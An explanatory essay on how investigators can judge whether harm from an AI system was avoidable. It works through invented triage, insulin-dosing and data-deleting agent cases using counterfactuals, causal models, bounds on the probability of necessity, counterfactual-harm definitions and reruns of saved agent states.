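# What observation can show about whether an AI system's harm was avoidable

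## What "avoidable", "unavoidable" and "unnecessary" claim

A harm is avoidable, roughly, if it would not have happened had someone acted differently. The question comes up after most serious failures of AI systems, in accident investigations, lawsuits, hospital reviews and company post-mortems, and the answer affects who pays, who faces charges and what engineers change. Observation alone rarely settles it. Investigators can recover logs, video and medical records of what happened, but not of what would have happened had someone acted differently. They have to infer that from accident rates, repeated runs of the system, reconstructions and simulations, expert judgement or proof. What this evidence can show depends on what people mean when they call a harm avoidable, unavoidable or unnecessary.

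### Three claims about one death

In an invented case, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage model, a program that scores each arriving patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sudden deterioration. Staff see patients in order of score, and a score of 60 or more sets off an alarm that brings a doctor at once. A 58-year-old woman comes in with back pain. The model gives her 41, which puts her ninth in the queue. After three hours in the waiting room, she dies of a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. Her family say her death was avoidable.

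They may be making a causal claim, that a different action would have prevented it because she would have reached surgery in time and lived if she had been at the top of the queue. They may also be making an availability claim, that somebody could have taken that action with what people knew that evening, before any post-mortem. They are very likely making a justification claim too, that saving her would not have meant sacrificing something as important, such as the life of another patient whose bedside the doctor would have had to leave.

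One of these claims can be true when the other is false. If the hospital's only surgical team was already operating on someone else, no place in the queue would have saved her, so the causal claim is false however careless the staff were. The causal claim may be true but the availability claim false if her back pain looked like everyone else's.

The terms follow from the claims. The harmful outcome is the particular bad result in dispute, here one woman's death and not the hospital's death rate. An alternative is the specific different action, design or safeguard with which we compare what happened. A harm is avoidable if some stated alternative, open to a stated actor at the time, would have prevented it, so the word covers the causal and availability claims together. It is unnecessary if it was avoidable and nothing that the alternative would have sacrificed or made worse justifies it.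 A justifying reason is a benefit secured, or a worse harm prevented, that would make it right to permit the harm. (Whether reasons that nobody can see might justify a harm is a separate dispute.)

A harm was "unavoidable" if no alternative open to the stated actor at the time would have prevented it. Showing this is harder than showing that a harm was avoidable, because it requires ruling out every alternative the actor had rather than finding one that would have prevented the harm.

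Finding the cause of a harm does not show whether the harm was avoidable either. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The heart attack caused his death, but the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Similarly, an inquiry might correctly trace the woman's death to her low ranking and still find that a higher one would not have saved her.

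### Avoidable by whom, when and by what standard

"The death was avoidable" is incomplete in the way that "the hospital is nearer" is incomplete without saying nearer than what. The claim is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the alternative, the actor, the time and the standard of conduct. The time matters because what people know and what they can do both change. A nurse at nine in the evening has the patient in front of her and a few minutes to decide, while the manager who configured the software months earlier had weeks to decide but didn't know about this patient.

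The standard is the easiest part to leave out. Green's *Death By Uber Part 2* examines the police investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. Green separates two senses of "avoidable". In the weak sense, a driver could possibly have avoided the crash, since one might by luck have glanced left and seen the pedestrian early. In the strong sense, an attentive driver would probably have avoided it. Green accepts that the Tempe crash was avoidable in the weak sense but disputes that it was in the strong sense, which is what an investigator needs to show to blame a driver for failing to avoid a crash.

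The same distinction applies to the triage case. A nurse who had lost a brother to a torn aorta might have asked whether the pain felt like tearing, and then rushed the woman to a doctor. So somebody could conceivably have avoided the death. Whether a competent nurse would have done so depends on how competent nurses usually act, and the record of this one death contains very little evidence about that. It also depends on where the threshold for competence is set. Green notes that transport engineers usually extend the range of normal behaviour to the 85th percentile of road users, so that it includes people who are slower but still normal. The same death may count as avoidable by the standard of an average nurse but unavoidable by the standard of a slower but acceptable one.

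Whether the same death was avoidable also depends on the alternative considered. For this one ranking, the alternative is that the nurse on duty overrides the score and moves the woman to the top. If the surgical team was free and would have saved her, then the override would have prevented her death. But seven patients had back pain that evening, and nothing in her notes set her apart from the other six, so a competent nurse would have left her where she was. By that standard, the nurse could not have avoided the death.

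Six months earlier, the hospital's safety lead had set the alarm threshold at 60. At a threshold of 40, the patient's score of 41 would have set off the alarm. If the safety lead also had an audit listing several patients with scores in the forties who had collapsed in the waiting room, then someone competent had both the means and a reason to act, and the death looks avoidable. But a lower threshold would also have set off alarms for other patients. If it had raised the number of alarms from ten a night to thirty, the doctor might have been at another bedside when hers sounded, which puts the causal claim back in doubt. Other patients might also have suffered while doctors answered false alarms, which bears on the justification claim.

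The board's earlier decision to deploy the model at all can also be questioned, since nurses could have kept sorting patients by hand. The board could have prevented her death by declining the software if nurses would have spotted her, but not if they would also have placed her low. If the model has cut waiting-room deaths from twelve a year to seven, the board can say that her death was avoidable and that saving five other lives a year justified the decision. But a system's benefit over having no system does not justify choosing it over a better version, so the family can fairly reply that the board could have bought the model and also paid for a second nurse to check the low scores.

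Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this form. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Both sides may agree that the patient would probably have lived with a human diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, the level of well-being below which a result counts as harm. They do not decide which side is right, and more data about the scan would not resolve the disagreement.

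In their main example, which concerns a self-driving car, the verdict depends on which options the analyst counts. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds. Its design allows a human driver ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, Bob would otherwise have been in a much worse collision, and the manufacturer can admit that it harmed him but argue that it was right to. Bob says that the car could have alerted him anyway, and that he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If he is right about his driving, the injury was avoidable and the manufacturer's justification fails. The two sides can agree on everything the sensors recorded and still disagree about which options should count.

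### What would have happened

The causal claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers and computer scientists have given different accounts of what makes such statements true.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It orders possible worlds, the ways the world might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true when, among the worlds where A holds, B holds in all those most similar to ours. Adding a detail to A can therefore reverse the verdict. In Lewis's example, quoted in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), a party would have been lively if Otto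 had come, dreary if Otto and Anna had both come, and lively again if Waldo had come as well. Similarly, the woman would have lived if she had been at the top of the queue, but she would have died if she had been at the top on a night when the surgeons were busy. Both statements can be true because the surgeons were actually free, so they are also free in the nearest world where she is at the top.

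The weak point is the word "similar", because the account can't settle a particular case until someone specifies which kind of similarity counts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, New York and San Francisco are similar in cost of living but not in topography. The nearest world in which the woman scores 75 might be one where the model has different internal settings and she has the same symptoms. It might instead be one where the model is the same and her pulse is faster, in which case she arrives sicker and may die anyway.

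In a causal model, the analyst lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for each one that depends on others in the list. Beckers and colleagues call these variables endogenous and call the rest, whose values come from outside the model, exogenous. To work out what would have happened if one variable had been different, the analyst replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. A small model of the triage case needs four variables: the score (S), whether a doctor arrives early (D), whether a surgical team is free (T) and whether the patient survives (L).

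- D = 1 if S is at least 60; otherwise D = 0.
- L = 1 if D = 1 and T = 1; otherwise L = 0.

The team was free that night (T = 1), but her score was 41 (S = 41), so no doctor was sent (D = 0) and she died (L = 0). If we set D to 1 by hand, her score stays at 41 and the team stays free, so she lives (L = 1). Setting D by hand cuts its link with the score, so sending a doctor doesn't change how sick she was. If the team had not been free (T = 0), she would have died whether D was 0 or 1.

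These models seem to escape the problem of similarity only partly. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop them, holds that they escape it because they rest directly on the mechanisms that produce events. But someone still has to choose the variables and their possible values, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about those choices. An analyst who left T out of the model would conclude that an early doctor always saves the patient. The advantage of these models is that a critic can see the omission in the equations.

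In practice the analyst often does not know the value of something like T, or how far the artery had torn when the woman arrived. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), a paper on software that generates driving video, sets out a remedy in three steps. Abduction infers the hidden state of the world from everything observed, including what happened afterwards. Action then makes the change, and prediction works out what follows from it. The paper contrasts this with direct prediction, which starts from the earlier footage and a new action and ignores how the episode really continued, so it can give the other cars movements they never made. In the hospital, a direct prediction would describe patients who look like this woman on arrival, while a counterfactual one would also use her post-mortem, which might show that the tear was already beyond repair.

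### Why only one outcome is on record

Statisticians express the same problem through potential outcomes. Before anyone decides the woman's place in the queue, she has two potential outcomes, one if she is placed high and one if she is placed low. After the decision, only one of them can ever be observed. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with a new surgery, but her doctors never learn this. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

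Researchers get round it for groups by comparing people who received different treatment. What they learn that way is an answer to a different question. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- Association asks what goes with what, written P(y | x). How often do patients with low scores die? The hospital's records can answer this, and the answer may be reassuring for a bad reason: low scorers die less often because most of them are not very ill.
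- Intervention asks what happens if we act, written P(y | do(x)). How many patients would die if the hospital moved everyone with a score in the forties to the front? A randomised trial could answer this.
- The counterfactual level asks what would have happened in this case, written P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): the probability of outcome y under action x, given that the actual action was x′ and the actual outcome y′. Would this woman, who waited and died, have lived if she had not waited?

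The triage model itself may have learned only at the level of association. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples with known answers, at that level. A model trained this way can learn which patients tend to die without learning which of them a doctor would save by seeing them promptly.

Evidence from one level is not generally enough to answer questions at a higher one. For experiments, Pearl's reason is that nobody can take the people who received a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. Similarly, engineers can rerun the triage software, but they cannot rerun what happened to the patient. The causal hierarchy theorem is a formal result on the same point. As *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) explains it, two causal models can agree on everything at one level and still disagree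 at a higher level.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example in which even a perfect trial would report the same results for a treatment that kills some patients and one that kills none. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, of whom half recover anyway, so the recovery rate is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. In both groups, 80% recover and 20% die. Everyone who died after treatment A would have died without it, but half of those who died after treatment B, or 10% of all patients given it, would have recovered without treatment. A family whose relative died after treatment B may therefore have a complaint that a family in the treatment A group does not.

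### The trouble with "necessary"

The technical name for the quantity that separates those two families is the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines it as the chance that an event would not have occurred without some action, given that the action and the event both occurred:

PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X is the action, Y is the harm, and Y<sub>x′</sub> is what would have happened to Y without X. The value is 0 for a death after treatment A and 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, for a death after treatment B. Civil courts use a related test, which Pearl describes as whether it is more likely than not that the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. That requires a value above one half, so the family in the second case would fall just short. Outside invented examples, the data rarely determine the value and usually give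 only bounds, the lowest and highest values they allow.

The probability of necessity concerns whether the *action* was necessary for the *harm*. The name can be seriously misread, because in ordinary speech a "necessary" harm is one that people had to accept, usually for the sake of something else, which is nearly the reverse. If an expert puts the probability at 0.9 for the low ranking and the woman's death, a hospital spokesman might think the death was 90% likely to have been necessary. The expert means that she would have had a 90% chance of living without the low ranking.

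A low value does not show that a harm was unavoidable, because it depends only on what would have happened without one particular action. A different ranking might not have helped the woman, even though a second surgical team would have saved her. A high value also does not show that a harm was unnecessary. Almost every surgical scar has a probability of necessity close to 1, because there would have been no scar without the operation, but few patients whose lives the operation saved would call the scar an unnecessary harm.

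## What rates across many cases imply about one case

The probability of necessity is the chance that a particular person harmed by an AI system would have escaped the harm without it. Most of the evidence about this probability comes from many cases. Investigators can often find out how frequently that kind of harm happens with the system and, if somebody has run a trial, how frequently it happens without it. These two rates can narrow the range of possible values for the probability, but they rarely determine it exactly. For the rare harms that AI systems usually cause, they may not narrow the range at all.

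### Why a perfect trial leaves the answer open

In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 hospital patients with diabetes are randomly split into two equal groups. An AI program sets the insulin doses for one group, and nurses set them for the other. In the AI group, 300 patients (30%) have a hypo, a dangerous drop in blood sugar, compared with 200 (20%) in the nurses' group. The family of one of the 300 asks whether he would have avoided the hypo if nurses had set his doses.

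Each patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen under each kind of dosing:

- Doomed patients have a hypo either way.
- Victims have a hypo with the program but not with the nurses.
- Rescued patients have a hypo with the nurses but not with the program.
- Immune patients never have one.

The 300 hypos under the program happened to doomed patients and victims, and the probability of necessity is the victims' share of them. The 200 hypos under the nurses happened to doomed and rescued patients. Because chance made the two halves of the trial alike, the same four numbers describe both, and they add up to 1,000. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so many different answers fit:

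| Doomed | Victims | Rescued | Immune | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 700 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1 |

A larger trial would measure the 30% and the 20% more precisely, but it would not add a fourth equation, because no patient goes through the same night twice with different dosing. For the same reason, a trial could not distinguish treatment A from treatment B in the previous section.

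### How far the two rates narrow it

The top and bottom rows of the table are the limits. Doomed patients cannot outnumber the 200 who have hypos with the nurses, so at least 100 of the 300 must be victims. At the other end, every victim would have been well with the nurses. There are 800 patients who are well with the nurses, so nothing stops all 300 from being victims. If p is the harm rate with the system and q is the rate without it, the same reasoning gives

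max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q) / p)

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived these bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* and showed that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more assumptions or data. The bounds hold only if there is no confounding, which means that whatever decides who gets the program must be unrelated to how patients would fare under either kind of dosing. Random assignment ensures this. If doctors had assigned their frailest patients to the program, the two rates would partly reflect frailty.

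Suppose the hospital repeats the trial in intensive care, where the rates are 90% with the program and 60% with the nurses. The lower bound is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, as before. But only 400 patients in 1,000 are well with the nurses, so at most 400 of the 900 hypos with the program can have happened to victims. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 0.33 and 0.44. A family from this ward with only these rates as evidence would fail the civil test of "more likely than not", because the whole range is below 0.5.

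The relative risk (RR), the rate with the system divided by the rate without it, is 1.5 on both wards. According to *Probabilities of Causation*, courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before they hold a defendant responsible. That threshold follows from the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR, which passes one half when RR passes 2. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 shows that the harm was probably avoidable by not using the product, but one below 2 doesn't show that it was probably unavoidable that way. On the general ward, the relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with every hypo having been avoidable by not using the system.

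The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, and few AI accidents are that common. For rare harms, the rates can therefore show that many were avoidable by not using the system, but they can't show that any would have happened anyway. If the harm is rare and the system lowers its rate, the lower bound is 0 and we learn nothing about the single case from the rates. The triage model in the previous section cut waiting-room deaths from twelve a year to seven. Those seven may all be among the twelve who would have died with nurses sorting the queue. Or the model may have saved all twelve, while seven other people died whom the nurses would have saved.

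More detailed data can move the answer a long way. Suppose that half the patients on the general ward have kidney disease, which slows the removal of insulin from the blood, and that the hospital now counts the two halves separately:

| Patients | Hypos with the program | Hypos with the nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease (half) | 60% | 0% |
| Healthy kidneys (half) | 0% | 40% |
| All patients | 30% | 20% |

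The totals haven't changed, but the probability of necessity is now exactly 1. Every hypo under the program happened to a patient with kidney disease, and no such patient has a hypo with the nurses, so not using the program would have avoided them all. But the nurses' dosing would have caused hypos in 40% of the patients with healthy kidneys. A better alternative would have been to use the program only for patients with healthy kidneys and leave the rest to the nurses. On these figures, nobody would then have had a hypo. Whether that alternative was open to the hospital at the time depends on whether anyone knew about the kidney problem, or should have looked for it.

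Had the data split differently, the answer might have fallen to one third. Anyone quoting bounds from a whole population should therefore say which patient characteristics they have ignored. They also can't divide the data too finely, because a rate of 0% among twelve patients is weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

### Assuming that the system never prevents a harm

Analysts often want a single number, and the usual way to get one is to assume monotonicity. Here this means that the program never prevents a hypo that would have happened with the nurses. Epidemiologists call the assumption "no prevention". It sets the number of rescued patients to zero, so the 200 hypos under the nurses must all belong to doomed patients, and the other 100 hypos under the program must belong to victims. The lower bound becomes the exact value:

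PN = (p − q) / p

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess risk ratio and often report it under names such as "attributable fraction". *Probabilities of Causation* objects to these names because the ratio compares two rates, and it measures attribution only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds. People who use the ratio seldom state either assumption.

Data can refute monotonicity, as the table of kidney patients does, because the program plainly rescues people with healthy kidneys. Tian and Pearl give a test for when investigators have both a trial and records from ordinary practice, where some people use the product and others don't. If the product never prevents the harm, the harm rate in ordinary practice must be at least the rate if nobody used the product and at most the rate if everybody did. A result outside that range means either that monotonicity is false or that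 the trial and the records describe different populations.

But data cannot confirm monotonicity. The first and third rows of the first table would produce identical trial results, although the program rescues nobody in the first and 200 patients in the third. Anyone defending the assumption has to argue from the mechanism. Monotonicity is plausible for a poison, which has no obvious way of preventing the illness it causes. It is much less plausible for AI systems that people deploy to reduce the harm in question, such as triage models and self-driving cars. These systems usually prevent some of that harm, which makes the "exact" value only a lower bound.

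Other assumptions also give a single number, which may be very different. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, assume that what would happen to a case under one action is independent of what would happen under another, given the known causes of the outcome. In the simplest version, the kind of dosing is the only known cause. A patient's hypo under the program then carries no information about how he would have fared with the nurses, so the probability of necessity is the share of all patients who are well with the nurses.

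| Ward | Bounds | If the program never prevents a hypo | If the two outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (30% and 20%) | 0.33 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Intensive care (90% and 60%) | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

On the general ward, the family would win or lose its case depending on which assumption is applied to the same trial. Galhotra and Halpern think that independence is reasonable when the analyst can observe everything that influences the outcome, leaving only chance, but they accept that a hidden factor can make it fail. Among patients there is nearly always some hidden factor, such as frailty, that makes the same people vulnerable under both kinds of dosing. There would then be more doomed patients than independence implies, and 0.80 would probably be too high. The size of the error is hard to estimate without measuring the factor.

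### What people's own choices can add

Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* that records of ordinary practice can be decisive when combined with the results of an experimental trial, though such records have a poor reputation in this kind of argument because people who choose a product differ from those who avoid it. Their example is an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr A, who had taken a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease.

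In the trial, 16 patients per thousand died with the drug and 14 per thousand died without it. The manufacturer calls this a minor increase. The excess risk ratio is (16 − 14) / 16, or 0.125, which suggests that the drug probably did not kill Mr A. The plaintiff replies that Mr A, unlike the people in the trial, chose the drug himself, and produces records of patients who made their own choice, in which 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At first sight, these records help the manufacturer even more.

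The argument that they don't takes three steps:

1. If none of these 2,000 patients had taken the drug, the trial's rate of 14 per thousand implies that 28 of them would have died.
2. The non-users did not take it, and 28 of them died. They account for all the deaths that would have happened without the drug.
3. So no user would have died without the drug. But two did die, and the drug must have killed both.

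Here the probability of necessity is 1 even without assuming monotonicity. We can't learn this from the trial alone, because it mixed patients who would normally choose the drug with patients who would avoid it. Terminally ill patients avoid this drug, so anyone who chose it and died was not terminally ill.

Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, and the result is fragile. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per thousand instead of 14, step 1 would give 30 expected deaths, and the two users might have been among them. The lower bound would fall from 1 to 0, and the probability could then be anything from 0 to 1. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) deals with how many subjects a study needs before its estimated bounds are reliable.

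Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, point out that the records in this example would add nothing to the trial if chance had also decided who got the treatment in ordinary practice. The records help only when people's choices are related to how they would respond to the treatment. A hospital that lets an AI program set every patient's dose will never collect such records, but it will if it lets nurses decide when to overrule the program. The confounding that makes those records misleading on their own would then help to narrow the bounds on a single case, provided the hospital also had a trial on the same kind of patient.

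Real decisions also tend to have more than two options and more than two outcomes. A triage nurse can send a patient to a bed, a chair, a scanner or home. The older method, a linear program, searches through every combination of how a patient might respond to each option and which option he actually got. With n options and n outcomes it needs nⁿ × n variables, which is 1,024 for four and more than 134 million for eight. Shu and Li prove that a set of explicit formulas gives the sharp bounds for any number of options and outcomes, so no search is necessary. Earlier work had checked the formulas only for three and four. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds by using what an analyst knows about which variables influence which, even when that knowledge is incomplete. Even with these results, sharp bounds can be wide, because the data are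 consistent with every value between them.

### From a probability to a measure of harm

The probability of necessity treats a bruise and a death alike, as harms that either happened or did not. Richens and colleagues define a quantity that takes severity into account. The counterfactual harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been, on average, if the agent had taken a default action instead, counting only the possibilities in which the person would have been better off:

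h(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and ā the default action. Each y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U is how good a result is for the person. Counterfactual benefit has the same form with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average results between the action and the default.

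Two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in how much harm they do under this definition. Suppose survival scores 1, death scores 0, and the default is no treatment, under which half the patients survive. Treatment A has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment B has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Both raise the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues separate them by letting the designer subtract an extra penalty for harm, whose weight they call harm aversion. With a weight of 1, A keeps its score of 0.8 and B drops to 0.7.

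For a patient who has already died, with outcomes scored in this way, counterfactual harm is the probability of necessity measured against a default that the analyst picks. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when the question is what a medicine did, and standard clinical practice when the question is negligence. For a death after treatment B, the value was one half because the default was no treatment. If the default is treatment A instead, the value is between one half and 1. A never kills anyone, so every patient who would have recovered untreated would also have recovered with A, and A might have cured some or all of the others. The family's claim is now stronger, without any new fact about the death, because the question is whether the doctor should have used the other drug rather than whether the doctor should have treated the patient.

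Beckers and colleagues object to any use of default actions in defining harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the actual action and the default are the same, so a definition that compares them gives a harm of zero. Yet most people would say that the medicine harmed the patient. Under their own definition, roughly, an action harms a person if the outcome falls below a default level of well-being and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. For example, Robin is not harmed when Batman decides against giving him golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect any. He might be harmed if he were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season.

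They also use a broader idea of cause, which lets the analyst hold other facts fixed as they actually were when testing whether an action caused an outcome. In one of their examples, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that may hold either refugees or rebels who are about to massacre the refugees. It bombs the camp, which turns out to hold the refugees. The rebels would have killed them all anyway, so the probability of necessity is 0. Beckers and colleagues still want to say that the drone harmed the refugees, and their definition allows this because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed no one.

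As with Batman and the cannonball, that does not make the deaths avoidable, because the rebels would have killed the refugees if the drone had not fired.

### Estimating harm from a tool that narrows choices

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) apply these definitions to decision aids that people already use. The tools they study give a person a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require the person to choose from it. Such tools can raise average accuracy, but they can also do harm, in the sense that someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the tool. This can happen most obviously when the correct answer isn't on the list.

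Their definition reverses the comparison made by Richens and colleagues. It compares what people answered without the tool with what they would have answered with it, so a developer can estimate the harm before exposing anyone to it. Two versions of monotonicity make the estimate possible. Under the stronger version, shortening the list never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one, as long as the correct answer stays on the list. Harm then happens only when the person was right alone and the list leaves out the correct answer, and a developer can count those cases. But no experiment can check the stronger version, because it concerns how the same person would answer with two different lists at the same moment.

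The weaker assumption is only that people are at least as accurate on average with the shorter list. An experiment can check this, but the assumption gives a range for the harm rate instead of an exact figure. The lower bound is the exact figure from the stronger assumption. The upper bound adds the cases in which the person was wrong alone and the correct answer is on the list. As an invented example, suppose a person working alone on 100 images gets 3 right where the tool would have left out the correct label, and 15 wrong where the tool would have kept it. The harm rate is 3% under the stronger assumption and anywhere from 3% to 18% under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the bounds is often large in their data too.

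Tests of the method used noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset held 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another held 194,407 answers from 2,751 people choosing from lists. Under the stronger assumption, every tool that left any label off its lists did some harm, and the settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. A developer who chooses the most accurate setting has therefore accepted some errors that people would not have made alone. The developer may have a good reason for that choice, but cannot claim that the errors were unavoidable. All of the evidence comes from one collection of everyday images, so we don't know whether the trade-off between accuracy and harm is similar in medicine.

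An inquiry may also ask whether the system represented the harm as avoidable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat an AI system as if it chose actions using an internal causal model, and define its beliefs as the probabilities that follow from that model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where people have observed it. Even then, observers can infer only a range for the system's estimate of counterfactual harm from its behaviour, for the same reason that a trial gives only a range. Two systems could act identically but have models that differ on whom their decisions harmed. Investigators would have to look inside a system to find out which model it has.

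### Whether to drop the question

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued against this whole line of enquiry because nobody can observe both potential outcomes of one person, so no data can test a claim about how the two are related. In his view, statisticians should drop such claims and compare the results of different actions across groups, which they can test. He would discard the division into doomed patients, victims, rescued and immune.

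Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, take the same side and add an example in which minimising counterfactual harm gives a doctor a circular ranking of three options for latent tuberculosis. The example ranks six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest stay as they are (4). With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects (5) and half develop an extensively drug-resistant form (2). With weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form (3).

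The doctor switches treatment whenever a patient is at least as likely to gain as to lose. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment, where the doctor started, than with weak antibiotics. The average score is 3.5 for all three options, so someone who compared averages would never have switched.

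This is a good reason not to choose policies by comparing them in pairs and counting winners and losers. It is a weaker objection to the definition of Richens and colleagues, which accounts for how much people gain or lose and measures every option against one default. If "no treatment" stays the default, each treatment gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. The example also doesn't address the question about someone who has already died, since nobody is choosing a policy in that case.

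The usual reply to Dawid is that people in law and medicine do ask about individuals. In Tian and Pearl's lawsuit, the manufacturer objects, much as Dawid does, that speculation about who would have lived is "purely metaphysical", but the court still has to decide whether the drug killed Mr A. The drug raises deaths from 14 to 16 per thousand, which is relevant to whether doctors should prescribe it but doesn't establish whether it killed him. A doctor reviewing a death with the family faces the same difficulty, because the family want to know about their relative, not the average patient.

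Data can bear on such questions, so Dawid's objection is also too sweeping if it implies otherwise. On the intensive care ward, the trial rules out any value above 0.44, and an expert who testified to 0.8 would be wrong on the evidence. The objection does hold within the bounds. On the general ward, the trial is consistent with any value from one third to 1, so an expert who gives the court a single figure has added an assumption that the trial cannot check. The expert should give the whole range first, then name the assumption and explain why it fits this patient.

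## Rerunning an AI system with one thing changed

Investigators can come much closer to repeating an event with software than with a patient in the insulin trial, who couldn't go through the same night twice. If a company has saved the state of an AI system from just before a harm, investigators can restore it, change one input, instruction or safeguard, and run the system again. They can repeat this hundreds of times, and nobody gets hurt as long as the system works on copies of the real files and accounts. Like a trial, this produces two rates, one with the change and one without it. But every run starts from the situation in which the harm happened, so the rates describe that situation rather than an average over a thousand different patients.

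In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to clear old test data from its servers. The agent mistakes a customer's order records for test data and deletes them. The customer says the loss was avoidable because the company could have told the agent to inspect every table before deleting it. Rerunning the agent with that alternative instruction added can test whether the instruction prevents the deletion.

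### What investigators have to restore

A transcript of what the agent wrote is not enough to rerun it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested a method that edits one step of a failed run and restarts the agents from there. They couldn't use the failure logs that other researchers had published, because messages alone do not support a replay. They had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step. For the deleted records, investigators would need at least:

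- the exact version of the model, with its settings
- everything the model read, including the company's standing instructions, the request and any earlier messages
- the output of every tool, such as the list of tables that the server returned
- the random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws
- the state of the environment, meaning the files, databases, clock and running programs.

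Restoring the correct seed may not be enough to reproduce a run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran a scripted program, with no language model, in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, restored it with the correct seed and compared what followed with the original run. Although the snapshots were identical byte for byte, the restored run departed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not include the original run's position in the random sequence, so the restored run started the sequence again from the beginning. Saving that position removed every difference.

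Five copies of each faulty snapshot agreed with one another at all 24 points, so an investigator who compared the reruns only with each other would have found nothing wrong. The final result was also the same every time, because the program retried each failed tool until it worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone drawing conclusions from reruns to report how often an unedited rerun matches the original. They did not measure how much such differences alter a language model's behaviour.

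Some parts of the original situation also can't be restored. If the agent in a rerun asks a colleague whether it may delete the table, the log contains no reply, because the original agent never asked. Investigators have to write one or have another program play the colleague. Live services change between the harm and the rerun, and recorded tool outputs help only while the agent makes the same requests as before, which may not be for long. In one small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 calls in the regenerated runs no longer corresponded to calls in the original. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists irreversible operations as another obstacle, since an agent that has sent a payment can't unsend it for a test.

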